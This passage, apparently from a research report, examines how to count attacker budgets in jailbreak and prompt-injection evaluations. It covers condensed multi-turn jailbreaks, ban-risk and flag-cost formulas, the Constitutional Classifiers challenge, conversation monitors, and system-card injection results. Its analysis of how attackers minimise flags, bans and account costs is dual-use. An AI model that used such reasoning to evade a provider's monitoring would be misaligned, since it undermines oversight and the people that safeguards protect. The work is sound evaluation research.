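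Sharing an attack has the opposite effect to blocking it. Once an attack is public, F is close to zero for everyone else, as it was for the institute's 10-minute test. The seven hours of expert time may therefore apply only to the first attacker.

#### Conversations condensed into one message

People can also reuse a successful conversation in a form that takes less effort. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules, with no human work on individual conversations, to condense the attacker's messages from each of 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks into one message. Professional red-teamers had written the original jailbreaks by hand in dozens of sessions. The study tested three formats of the condensed message against the original conversations on four models from 2024 or earlier. An automated judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 and counted 0.25 or more as a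 success.

| Target | Original conversation | One message, worst to best format | Any of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's main figures, in the last column, compare the highest score from three messages with the score from one conversation. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case. The comparison is unfair because it allows three attempts against one, although three messages still take fewer target calls than a conversation of four or more turns. With a single format, condensing the conversation helped on Mistral 7B, hurt on Llama 3 70B and gave mixed results on the two OpenAI models.

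The condensed messages were weaker when only the most harmful replies counted. On GPT-4o-mini, 31.7% of the original conversations got the maximum score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the single messages, depending on the format. On Llama 3 70B, 16.0% of the conversations got it, compared with 10.1% to 11.2% of the single messages.

Even so, most of these attacks did not need the back-and-forth once people had worked out what to write. A condensed message also contained 60% fewer tokens, about 1,100 compared with 2,700. Sending all three formats would cancel that reduction by the paper's count. But that count includes each conversation's history only once instead of at every turn, so it understates how many tokens the original conversations used.

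A budget in human hours therefore measures the time the professionals needed to create the attacks, which a later attacker can send in seconds. Each condensed message serves only the request it was written for, so reusing it saves time when the attacker moves to another model or repeats a request. Unlike a universal jailbreak, it does not reduce the effort needed for a new request.

### Several budgets from one public test

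Anthropic counted the attacker budget in several units in its public test of Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. The classifiers are filters that screen what users send to a Claude model and what it writes back. For about a week, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get past them on eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and estimated that the participants worked 3,700 hours in total. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

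| Unit | Whole test | Average per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | about 7 days | up to 7 days |
| Working time | 3,700 hours | 11 hours |
| Chats | over 300,000 | about 890 |

"The classifiers held for days" and "the classifiers held for thousands of hours" could both describe this test. One person working 40 hours a week would need almost two years to work 3,700 hours, but the participants did it in a week by working in parallel. On average, about 22 people were working at any time of day or night.

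Over 300,000 chats in 3,700 hours is one every 44 seconds, which is very fast for whole conversations. Many of the "chats" were probably single messages, or came from participants who used software to send them. The number of target calls equals the number of chats if each chat was a single message, and is higher if some were longer conversations.

Dividing the hours by the results gives 925 hours for each participant who passed every level, and 3,700 hours for the one universal jailbreak. The second figure is more than 500 times the seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute's expert needed for its later system, but the classifiers were not necessarily 500 times harder to beat. Members of the public varied in skill, and many must have tried the same ideas without knowing it. The total also includes the hours of everyone who failed, while the institute's figure covers only one successful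 search. The person who found the universal jailbreak may have spent far less than 3,700 hours on it, and anyone who copied it afterwards would have needed almost no time.

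## Counting what the provider can detect: refusals, flags and accounts

An attacker with plenty of money and time can still fail if the provider closes their account. A budget counted in target calls gives every call the same weight, but on a monitored service some calls add much more to this risk than others. A harmless opening question adds almost nothing, while a request that the target refuses or a filter flags may end the conversation or bring a ban closer.

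Detection is nevertheless a common reason for counting calls. He and colleagues point out that repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings, restrictions or suspension, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* also cites the risk of detection. Both papers test only single-turn attacks, in which nearly every call contains some version of the harmful request, so the number of calls is close to the number of suspicious ones. In a multi-turn attack the two numbers can differ widely. The target refused only 4 of the 12 calls in the invented log, whereas an attacker who sent 12 separate messages and succeeded with the last would have received 11 refusals.

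A refusal also differs from a flag. The target model produces a refusal, which the attacker sees, while the provider's monitoring system records a flag, perhaps without anyone being notified. A blocked reply is ambiguous because, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the company may delay or withhold a reply while automated safeguards check it, and a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. An outside tester can therefore count refusals and blocked replies, but usually not flags.

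### A higher price for flagged calls

The idea of charging more for some calls is older than multi-turn jailbreaking. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, applied it to image filters. In the attacks they study, someone keeps altering a prohibited image until the filter accepts it. They measure the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

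where Q_total is the number of images submitted, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any submission, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag, such as a step towards suspension.

Earlier attacks tried to minimize only the total number of queries. In a standard image-recognition test, the classifier flagged at least half of their queries. Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions that drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, although some needed hundreds of times as many queries in total. The table compares an original attack with its redesigned version against a commercial filter for adult images.

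| Measure | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts, at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

The redesigned attack makes more queries in total than the original but triggers fewer flags and uses fewer accounts. With these figures, it has the lower overall cost whenever c_flagged is more than about 0.9 times c₀. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that c_flagged is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀ on social media, partly by guesswork from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter. The account numbers are also hypothetical, because they assume Facebook's rule of a one-day restriction after seven violations, while the filter in the experiment did not penalize anyone for flagged images.

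The same formula gives different totals for two attacks that each make 12 calls. If every call adds 1 and each refusal adds another 10, the invented log, with 4 refusals, totals 12 + 40 = 52, and the 12 separate messages, with 11 refusals, total 12 + 110 = 122.

The formula suits conversations less well than images. Debenedetti and colleagues assume a filter that classifies each image separately, and they leave out monitors that look for patterns across a user's queries. A monitor that checks a whole conversation may flag a message only because of the messages before it, so nobody can tell how much a message should count toward the budget without knowing those earlier messages.

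### The chance of success before a ban

Prices do not show how likely an attacker is to succeed before losing access. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, leads to a ban with probability b, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Let P be the chance of a success before a ban. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it ends with neither result and the attacker is back at the start, so

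P = s + (1 − s − b)P,

which gives

P = s/(s + b).

In the earlier invented pair, a single message succeeds 8% of the time and a six-call conversation 35% of the time. If 5% of failed attempts lead to a ban, b is 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046 for the message and 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0325 for the conversation. The last row of the table assumes that the provider monitors whole conversations and bans the attacker after 20% of failed ones.

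| Attack | Ban risk per failed attempt | Success before a ban | Bans per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 5% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Six-call conversation | 5% | 92% | 0.09 |
| Six-call conversation | 20% | 73% | 0.37 |

Single messages did slightly better than conversations when both used the same number of calls, but conversations do far better when every failed attempt carries the same risk of a ban. The attacker sends an average of 7.9 single messages before a success or a ban, compared with 2.6 conversations, which take about 16 calls in total. Monitoring whole conversations removes much of the conversations' advantage, and the two attacks would do equally well if 31% of failed conversations led to a ban.

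The last column gives the budget in accounts. If the attacker continues on a new account after each ban, the average number of accounts lost per success is b/s. At a 5% ban risk, an attacker would lose about 58 accounts per 100 successes with single messages and about 9 with conversations.

These results assume that the harmless calls in a conversation never cause a ban. If every call except the successful one carried the same 5% chance of a ban, the conversation would succeed before a ban only 52% of the time, and single messages would again do better, at 63%. Counting calls is therefore a reasonable way to measure exposure if the provider treats all calls alike, but a poor one if it reacts mainly to openly harmful requests.

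Uneven difficulty also affects the chance of success before a ban, because s is zero on a goal that the attack can never reach, and a persistent attacker always ends up banned. In the earlier version of the pair, where half the goals are out of reach and the success rates on the others are 16% for single messages and 70% for conversations, a 5% ban risk lowers the overall chances of success before a ban to 40% and 49%, respectively.

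### A discount for extra calls

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (October 2026) builds the risk of detection into the success rate itself. Its reasoning is that each extra call gives the provider another opportunity to notice the attack and intervene. The measure, ASR-STEP, gives each goal the score

max{0, S − c(K/N)²},

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the largest K allowed. The constant c, which the paper sets at 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. A success on the first call scores 1, a success halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and a success at the limit scores 0.8. ASR-STEP is the average score over all goals.

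The paper applies it to GCG with up to 250 steps, PAIR with 20, and PAP, which rewrites the request once in a persuasive form. The table gives the ordinary success rate and then ASR-STEP, both measured on about 100 goals per target.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2%, unchanged |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0%, unchanged |
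| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8%, unchanged |

PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 0.8 times its success rates because PAIR always used all 20 steps. Every success received the full penalty, no matter how early the first harmful reply came, so the discounted scores add no information beyond the success rates.

The ranking can depend on the constant c. On Mistral 7B, PAIR has the higher success rate, but PAP leads by 0.2 points with c = 0.2, while PAIR would still lead with c = 0.19. On Zephyr 7B, c above about 0.34 would put GCG ahead of PAIR. The paper gives no evidence from real monitoring for choosing one value over another.

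The penalty probably does not measure detection at all. The researchers ran all three targets on their own hardware without a detector, and they acknowledge that the effectiveness of detection still needs testing. GCG needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an attacker would normally run it on a private copy, where no provider can see the steps. If the attacker then sent the finished prompt to a monitored service, the provider would see one call rather than 250.

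The penalty also depends on each attack's own limit. GCG's scores imply that its successful runs typically counted more than 200 steps, yet they lost only about 15% of their value. PAIR's successful runs lost 20% after 20 steps. If PAIR's steps counted against a limit of 250, its penalty would be about 0.1%.

The idea that every call risks detection does not imply a quadratic curve either. If each extra call had the same chance d of detection, a share (1 − d)ᴷ of attacks would remain undetected after K extra calls, and the discount would grow fastest at the start, where the quadratic discount grows slowest. To produce a 20% discount at the limit, d would have to be about 1.2% for PAIR and 0.09% for GCG, and the paper gives no reason to think a provider would be 13 times as likely to notice a call from PAIR as one from GCG.

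Finally, ASR-STEP gives a failed run a score of zero whether it took one call or 250, although in the ban formula the risk comes from failed attempts. ASR-STEP is a reasonable way to reward early success, but a tester who wants to know about detection would have to record what a monitor flags.

### Stopping a conversation in time

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) runs a monitor as a defence. The monitor scores the conversation's safety after every turn and stops the conversation when the score falls to a set threshold, before the user sees the latest reply. The score combines an existing filter's verdict with a measure of how unusual the turn is compared with ordinary use.

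To set the threshold, the developer needs n malicious conversations, each labelled with the last turn at which stopping would still be in time. The developer also chooses a target γ, the share of attacks to stop in time. The method selects the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of the n conversations in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, it has to stop 55 of them. With fewer than 19 conversations, no threshold can meet this requirement for a 95% target, so the method blocks everything.

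This guarantees that a new malicious conversation ends in time with probability at least γ, so the attack success rate is at most 1 − γ. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, but a poor one achieves it by stopping many harmless conversations too. The table shows the attack success rate when each defence stops 5% of harmless conversations. The compliant target has instructions to put helpfulness before safety.

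| Source of the attacks | Normal target: best existing filter | Normal target: Conf-Guard | Compliant target: best existing filter | Compliant target: Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 31.4% | 19.8% | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini model | 9.6% | 10.1% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT model | 5.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Conf-Guard helped most against attacks written by people, which were also the hardest to stop. On the compliant target model, allowing Conf-Guard to stop 15% of harmless conversations instead of 5% cut the success rate of these attacks from 47% to 19%. A developer could set a 95% target for such attacks and the guarantee would still hold, but Conf-Guard would probably stop many more harmless conversations.

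The guarantee assumes exchangeability. Roughly, the new attack and the attacks used to set the threshold must all come from the same pool of attackers, as if drawn at random. The attackers may adapt within a conversation, but the pool must not change. To test a violation of this assumption, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem set the threshold with ten attack strategies and then used three others. The defence still met its target in most cases, but not all. Real attackers keep inventing methods, so a developer cannot treat the guaranteed figure as a permanent limit on their success.

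It is also a limit for one conversation, and an attacker who can restart freely will succeed more often. What a stopped conversation costs the attacker therefore matters as much as how often the defence stops one. With a 10% chance of success per conversation, the ban formula gives these results:

| Share of stopped conversations that lead to a ban | Success before a ban |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% |
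| 100% | 10% |

On existing services, ending a conversation need not affect the user's account. For example, Claude can end a chat, but Anthropic says the user's other conversations continue and the user can start a new one immediately. The user can also edit earlier messages to create a new branch of the ended chat. The attacker then loses at most one conversation, and the number of accounts used stays the same.

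### What providers disclose about bans

Providers describe the steps that lead to a ban in some detail. According to its developer guide, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly exceeds a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the developer supplies an identifier for each one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar temporary restrictions for suspicious cybersecurity activity, also based on unspecified thresholds. OpenAI may permanently close an account for policy violations or repeated misuse.

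Anthropic likewise lists repeated violations among its reasons for banning accounts. For API customers, warnings depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, so the attempts in a large test are not independent. A tester who runs 200 goals from one account could cross a threshold that an attacker with one goal would not approach, so the tester's ban rate may overstate that attacker's risk.

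The ban formula also fits thresholds poorly because it assumes a constant risk. With a 5% risk per failure, a ban comes after 20 failures on average, and the invented single message succeeds before the ban 63% of the time. If the provider instead banned every account at the twentieth failure, the message would succeed before the ban 81% of the time. The average number of failures is the same, but a fixed threshold never bans an account before its twentieth failure.

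He and colleagues give rate limits as another reason to count target calls. These limits apply to harmless and harmful calls alike, and they usually only delay the next call, while a ban prevents further calls from that account.

None of these descriptions gives the probability that a harmful request leads to a ban, and providers rarely publish such figures. They publish totals instead. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. To calculate a ban risk from these totals, a reader would need to know the number of violations, including those Anthropic missed, and subtract bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. The increase could reflect more violations, more users or stricter enforcement. In the first half of 2026,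 Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so some bans were mistaken.

### Measuring bans without banning the testers

A developer can measure things that outsiders cannot, but closing testers' accounts would interrupt the search for weaknesses. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose that a hypothetical developer split the work between two teams. In the main test, the red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team estimates the size of that penalty by testing how long it takes to regain access after a ban. For methods that would be illegal to try, the estimate relies on expert judgement.

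Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in seven hours and would have had three accounts banned along the way. If regaining access takes five hours each time, the recorded effort is 7 + 3 × 5 = 22 hours. The testers still have a reason to avoid bans, and the developer gets a single figure that covers both time and lost accounts.

That figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the time per ban. If regaining access took one hour instead of five, the total would be 10 hours. Clymer and colleagues' procedure also includes customer identity checks, which make a lost account harder to replace. Stricter checks would raise the recorded effort even if the model were no harder to jailbreak.

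## Matching the unit to the attacker and reporting it

Losing an account stops some attackers but hardly affects others, so a tester modeling a particular attacker should find the limit that attacker would reach first and report success in the unit of that limit. The table lists the likely first limit for five attackers.

| Attacker | Limit likely to bind first | Unit to report |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a chat product | Patience | Messages typed |
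| Scripted user of a paid interface | Accounts | Refusals and flags, alongside target calls |
| Skilled group seeking a universal jailbreak | Expert time | Expert hours, alongside machine time |
| Someone who plants instructions for an AI agent | Number of times an agent reads them | Planted attempts |
| Holder of downloadable weights | Hardware, or the model's own ability | Computation |

### Casual users

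A casual user types every message by hand. At a minute each, 100 messages take more than an hour and a half, and most people who are merely curious would stop long before that. A suitable measure is success within about ten typed messages, including edited messages that the user resends.

A casual user can also paste in a jailbreak that an expert spent weeks developing, and many long attacks can be condensed into one message. A test that models casual users should therefore include jailbreaks that are already public, but the user's patience should still set the attack budget.

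The provider may care more about the total number of harmful conversations than about any one user's chance of getting a harmful reply. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and a service handles 50 million a day, it will have 500 harmful conversations a day. To estimate this total, the tester needs the rate per ordinary conversation, because a best-of-k rate describes someone who tries k times.

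### Scripted users and the price of an account

Someone who runs a script against a paid interface has far more patience, and tokens are cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A ten-turn conversation with 100-token messages and 300-token replies costs about 27 cents without caching, so $1,000 pays for almost 3,700 of them. If 5% of failed conversations lead to a ban, the attacker loses the account after 20 failures on average, which cost less than $6 in total.

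This attacker may be able to replace accounts cheaply, in which case bans only add to the bill. Let p be the token cost of one attempt and A the price of a new account. With s and b again standing for the chances of success and of a ban per attempt, the average cost per success is

(p + bA)/s.

The table applies this to the hypothetical single message and six-call conversation, assuming a 5% ban risk per failed attempt and Fable 5.2's prices. It leaves out the attacker model and the judge.

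| Price of a new account | Cost per success: single messages | Cost per success: conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.16 | $0.36 |
| $1 | $0.74 | $0.45 |
| $10 | $5.91 | $1.29 |
| $100 | $57.66 | $9.64 |

Single messages are cheaper only if an account costs less than about 41 cents, so cheap accounts can reverse the ranking. Counting refusals and flags is still useful because readers can then apply whatever account price they think is realistic.

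### Skilled groups and attacks that expire

Expert time is usually the scarcest resource for a group seeking a universal jailbreak, so expert hours were a sensible unit for the 40-fold gap that the UK AI Security Institute found. Automation could change which resource is scarcest. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a red-teaming model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it because existing red-teaming methods did not scale.

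If a program like this does the searching, a jailbreak may take few expert hours but many target calls. On a monitored service, the group would then risk being banned, as the scripted user does. It could avoid that by searching on a private copy of an open model, but the resulting attack might not work on the real target. Expert hours are still informative for groups without such a program, if the tester reports which tools the experts used.

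An attack found by a successful search may also stop working quickly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases. Concern about that technique had led to US export controls. If each try still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each failure carried a 5% chance of a ban, the chance of success before a ban would be only 17%. The attacker would then be limited by accounts rather than expert hours, so testers should also report how long an attack kept working.

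The parties also have to agree on what counts as success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The number of hours an attack took is hard to interpret unless the tester fixes the list of requests, and the share of them that the attack must unlock, before the search begins.

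### Instructions planted for an agent

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in content that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells the agent to forward private messages. The attacker may never see a reply and cannot roll back the conversation, so the natural way to count the budget is by the number of times an agent reads a planted instruction.

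The same average success rate can describe very different risks. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 people with similar agents, and such attacks succeed 0.1% of the time. If each agent has an independent chance of being compromised, the attacker can expect one success and has a 63% chance of at least one. If success depends entirely on the email's wording, one email in 1,000 compromises all 1,000 agents and the rest compromise none. Testers can distinguish these cases by reporting how successes cluster by attack and by scenario.

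Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts raise their risk of detection. This argument is convincing for a company's private system but weaker for a product anyone can buy, because the attacker can practise on a personal copy and see every reply. In that case, the tester should report two budgets, one for rehearsal with full feedback and one for live attempts with little or no feedback.

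### Holders of downloadable weights

Nobody can ban or rate-limit an attacker who has downloaded the model, and rollbacks take only computing time. Floating-point operations, which Ehghaghi and colleagues propose as a common unit, are a good measure of this attacker's budget.

Someone who holds the model's weights and has some technical skill may not need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. For example, if retraining takes ten hours of processor time and a jailbreak adds one minute to each request, retraining takes less total time for anyone with more than 600 requests. A test that counts only conversations would overestimate the effort this person needs.

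The model's ability may be the tighter limit. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used external data to estimate that open models trail proprietary ones by four to eight months. An attacker who cannot get past a provider's safeguards might therefore wait for an open model of similar ability. If the gap stays that short, a safeguard that would take years to defeat may delay a patient attacker by only a few months.

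### What developers and governments publish

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed results for prompt injection. The table shows results from three of its tests, without the probes Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions.

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Source of the attacks | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | Program trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 31 |
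| Computer use | 14 | 200 | Program optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 2 |
| Browser | 110 | 10 | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 |

If every coding attempt had the same 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly break all 40 scenarios. Nine were never broken, which shows how unevenly the successes were distributed. In computer use, the per-attempt and per-scenario rates rank models differently. Fable 5.1 had two successes in two scenarios, while Opus 5, with extended thinking on, had five in a single scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks more robust by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, although Anthropic rightly treats a difference this small as noise.

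The reset rule is less clear than the cap of 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic describes attackers who refine their attacks in response to the model, but it also says that the security firm Gray Swan runs the trained coding attacker "unchanged" against the latest models, so a reader can't tell whether the attacker's last attempt at a scenario benefits from the first 199. The 200 attempts exclude those used in training.

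A report should also describe the target carefully. When a safety classifier blocked a coding request, the system passed it to the older Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 9.26% is a fair result for the combined system, but it is almost no evidence about Fable 5.1 alone.

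Anthropic also reports a benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. Anthropic leaves out of the comparison models that the competitors had attacked, because some of the attacks exploit those models' particular weaknesses. However, the other companies' models may have had extra safeguards, while the Claude models ran without their injection-specific ones.

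In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, the centre's predecessor, had published a test in which it tried to hijack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it made 25 attempts with each attack instead of one, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Changes in the tests make it hard to track progress over time. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark had success rates of 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. The newer results stop at 15 attempts and use different attacks. The browser test has also changed. VentureBeat counted 129 environments in the card for Opus 4.8 and 110 for Fable 5.1.

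Success rates are also imprecise when a test has few scenarios. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. If that test had the same 14 scenarios as the later one, the 200-attempt rates represent 11 and 8 successful scenarios, and one more or one fewer success would change either rate by about seven percentage points.

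Developers use different units for jailbreaks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives machine hours, months of testing and expert hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Severity describes how bad a jailbreak is, so a reader also needs to know how long the testers searched. The card's multi-turn results improved in conversations about biological weapons but declined in those about surveillance and influence operations, a difference that one overall success rate would hide.

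Presentation can also obscure published results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for placing safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline, including weaker resistance to prompt injection in Mythos 5. It finds comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A table with the same rows for every release would make such regressions easier to spot.

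### Attack potential

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, combines several kinds of effort into a score called attack potential by adding points for five factors. The last two columns below give illustrative scores for two searches for a jailbreak.

| Factor | Range of points | A few hours, with inside information | One month, with public information |
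|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 0 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 7 | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | 14 |

A total of 10 to 13 is rated "enhanced-basic" and 14 to 19 "moderate", so the two searches get different ratings. The first resembles the UK institute's test of GPT-5.6, where testers could see the policy wording and the filters' verdicts. The second adds four points for access because the attacker has to avoid bans. The method also counts inside information, which a figure in hours leaves out.

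Its time scale is too coarse for current language models. Ten minutes and seven hours both score zero, so the score wouldn't show the institute's 40-fold difference unless the slower attack also required more expertise. The points also fix the relative weights of the factors. Sensitive knowledge adds seven points, the same as extending an attack from one day to two months, and nobody has shown that this equivalence holds for jailbreaks. Smartcard evaluators give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, which would also suit universal jailbreaks.

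### From effort to risk

A safety case goes further by asking how much harm the extra effort prevents. The approach of Clymer and colleagues, whose penalty for simulated bans appeared earlier, feeds the measured effort into a model of how many people would persist and what they could then do. In a much simplified form,

expected extra incidents per year = N · S(h) · d,

where N is the number of people who try each year, S(h) is the share willing to spend h hours on the safeguards, and d is the increase in each person's chance of causing an incident once they have the model's help.

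Suppose 1,000 people try, d is 0.1%, and the share still trying falls exponentially, with people giving up after 20 hours on average.

| Effort needed | Share who persist | Expected extra incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 0.99 |
| 7 hours | 70% | 0.70 |
| 22 hours | 33% | 0.33 |
| 100 hours | 0.7% | 0.007 |

Raising the effort 42-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, prevents less than a third of the incidents, but raising it another 14-fold prevents almost all the rest. The benefit of an extra hour therefore depends on how persistent attackers are, which a red team can't measure.

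The value of d is also hard to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with frontier models as for those with only the internet. If 10% succeed with the internet alone, that ratio implies that 34% succeed with a model, and its 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 implies a range of 24% to 47%. Writing a protocol is still far from causing an incident, so a safety case also needs evidence for the remaining steps.

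Published jailbreaks are a serious problem for this kind of argument. If somebody posts a working attack, h falls close to zero for everyone at once, and the expected number of incidents in the example returns to about one a year. A developer relying on this argument would have to watch for public attacks and update h whenever one appeared.

### One common unit or several

The best argument for a common unit is that it makes results easier to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that success rates measured with different budgets estimate different quantities. If every tester reported success after 10 and 100 target calls, readers could at least compare results on the same target and goals. A common unit also makes it harder for researchers to pick the unit that favours their attack.

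Attacker budgets are more realistic when counted in several units, because the same cap limits different attackers differently. A cap of 100 calls is generous for a casual user, moderate for a script and irrelevant to someone who plants a single web page. Converting everything into dollars does not solve this, because attackers face different prices. Raising the price of an account from nothing to $1 was enough to reverse the order of the two invented attacks.

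Testers can get most of both benefits by choosing one main unit before the test and publishing the raw counts for the others. Readers can then apply their own conversion rates to the raw counts, which they could not recover from a dollar figure or an attack-potential score. Target calls are a reasonable main unit for tests run through an interface, since they are easy to count and do not depend on prices.

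### Several attack configurations

Even a complete budget describes only the attack that the tester ran. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers should measure progress partly by how clearly they explain the assumptions, budgets and evaluation choices behind a success rate. They also divided an attack into five interchangeable parts: the judge, the strategy, the method of writing messages, the method of revising them, and the rules for continuing or restarting.

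The five attacks Zhang and colleagues studied use two kinds of judge, two kinds of strategy, two ways of writing messages, three ways of revising them and three kinds of control rule. These allow 72 combinations, of which the published attacks cover five. Some of the others may make little sense, but CrescendoX, which they built from parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming, outperformed both on 19 of 21 targets. A developer who tested only the two original attacks would have overestimated the robustness of most of those models.

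Anthropic's coding results show that a different attack can also reverse the ranking of the target models. Gray Swan ran a second version of its attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The number of attempts stayed at 200 per scenario, and both target models had extended thinking on.

| Target | Successful attempts: original attacker | Successful attempts: stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
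| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |

Opus 5 was more robust against the original attacker, and Fable 5.1 was more robust against the stronger one. Much of Fable 5.1's result depends on how often the attack triggers the switch to Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came from those requests. Counting success by scenario would have hidden the reversal in the second test, where the attacker broke 38 of 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and all 40 for Opus 5.

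When a report covers several configurations, each needs its own curve, and any rate that combines them needs to be reported with their combined budget. For example, if a tester runs five attacks with 50 calls each and counts a goal as reached when any of them succeeds, the budget is 250 calls.

### A worked reporting table

The table below shows results from an invented test of one model through a stateless interface with no bans. One configuration sends rewritten single messages, and the other holds conversations. Both try the same 100 goals.

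| What to report | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Caps per goal | 24 target calls | 24 target calls, in up to 4 conversations of 6 calls |
| Reset rule | New conversation for each message | Roll back one exchange after a refusal, restart after 6 calls |
| Remembered between attempts | Earlier messages and replies for the same goal | Notes on failed conversations for the same goal |
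| Practice before the test | None | 600 target calls on other goals |
| Stopping rule | First reply the judge accepts, or the cap | First reply the judge accepts, or the cap |
| Success within 3, 6, 12 and 24 target calls | 20%, 30%, 40%, 48% | 4%, 32%, 45%, 56% |
| Success within 1, 2 and 4 conversations | 9%, 15%, 24% | 32%, 45%, 56% |
| Success with at most 2 refusals | 22% | 41% |
| Total target calls | 1,568 | 1,559 |
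| Refused calls | 1,240 | 395 |
| Calls discarded by rollback | 0 | 310 |
| Attacker-model calls | 1,568 | 1,831 |
| Judge calls | 1,568 | 1,559 |

Single messages are well ahead after three target calls, and conversations are slightly ahead after six. With 100 goals, a lead of a few points could be chance. The difference in refusals is much larger, at about 26 per success for single messages and about seven for conversations, which would matter to a scripted user at risk of a ban.

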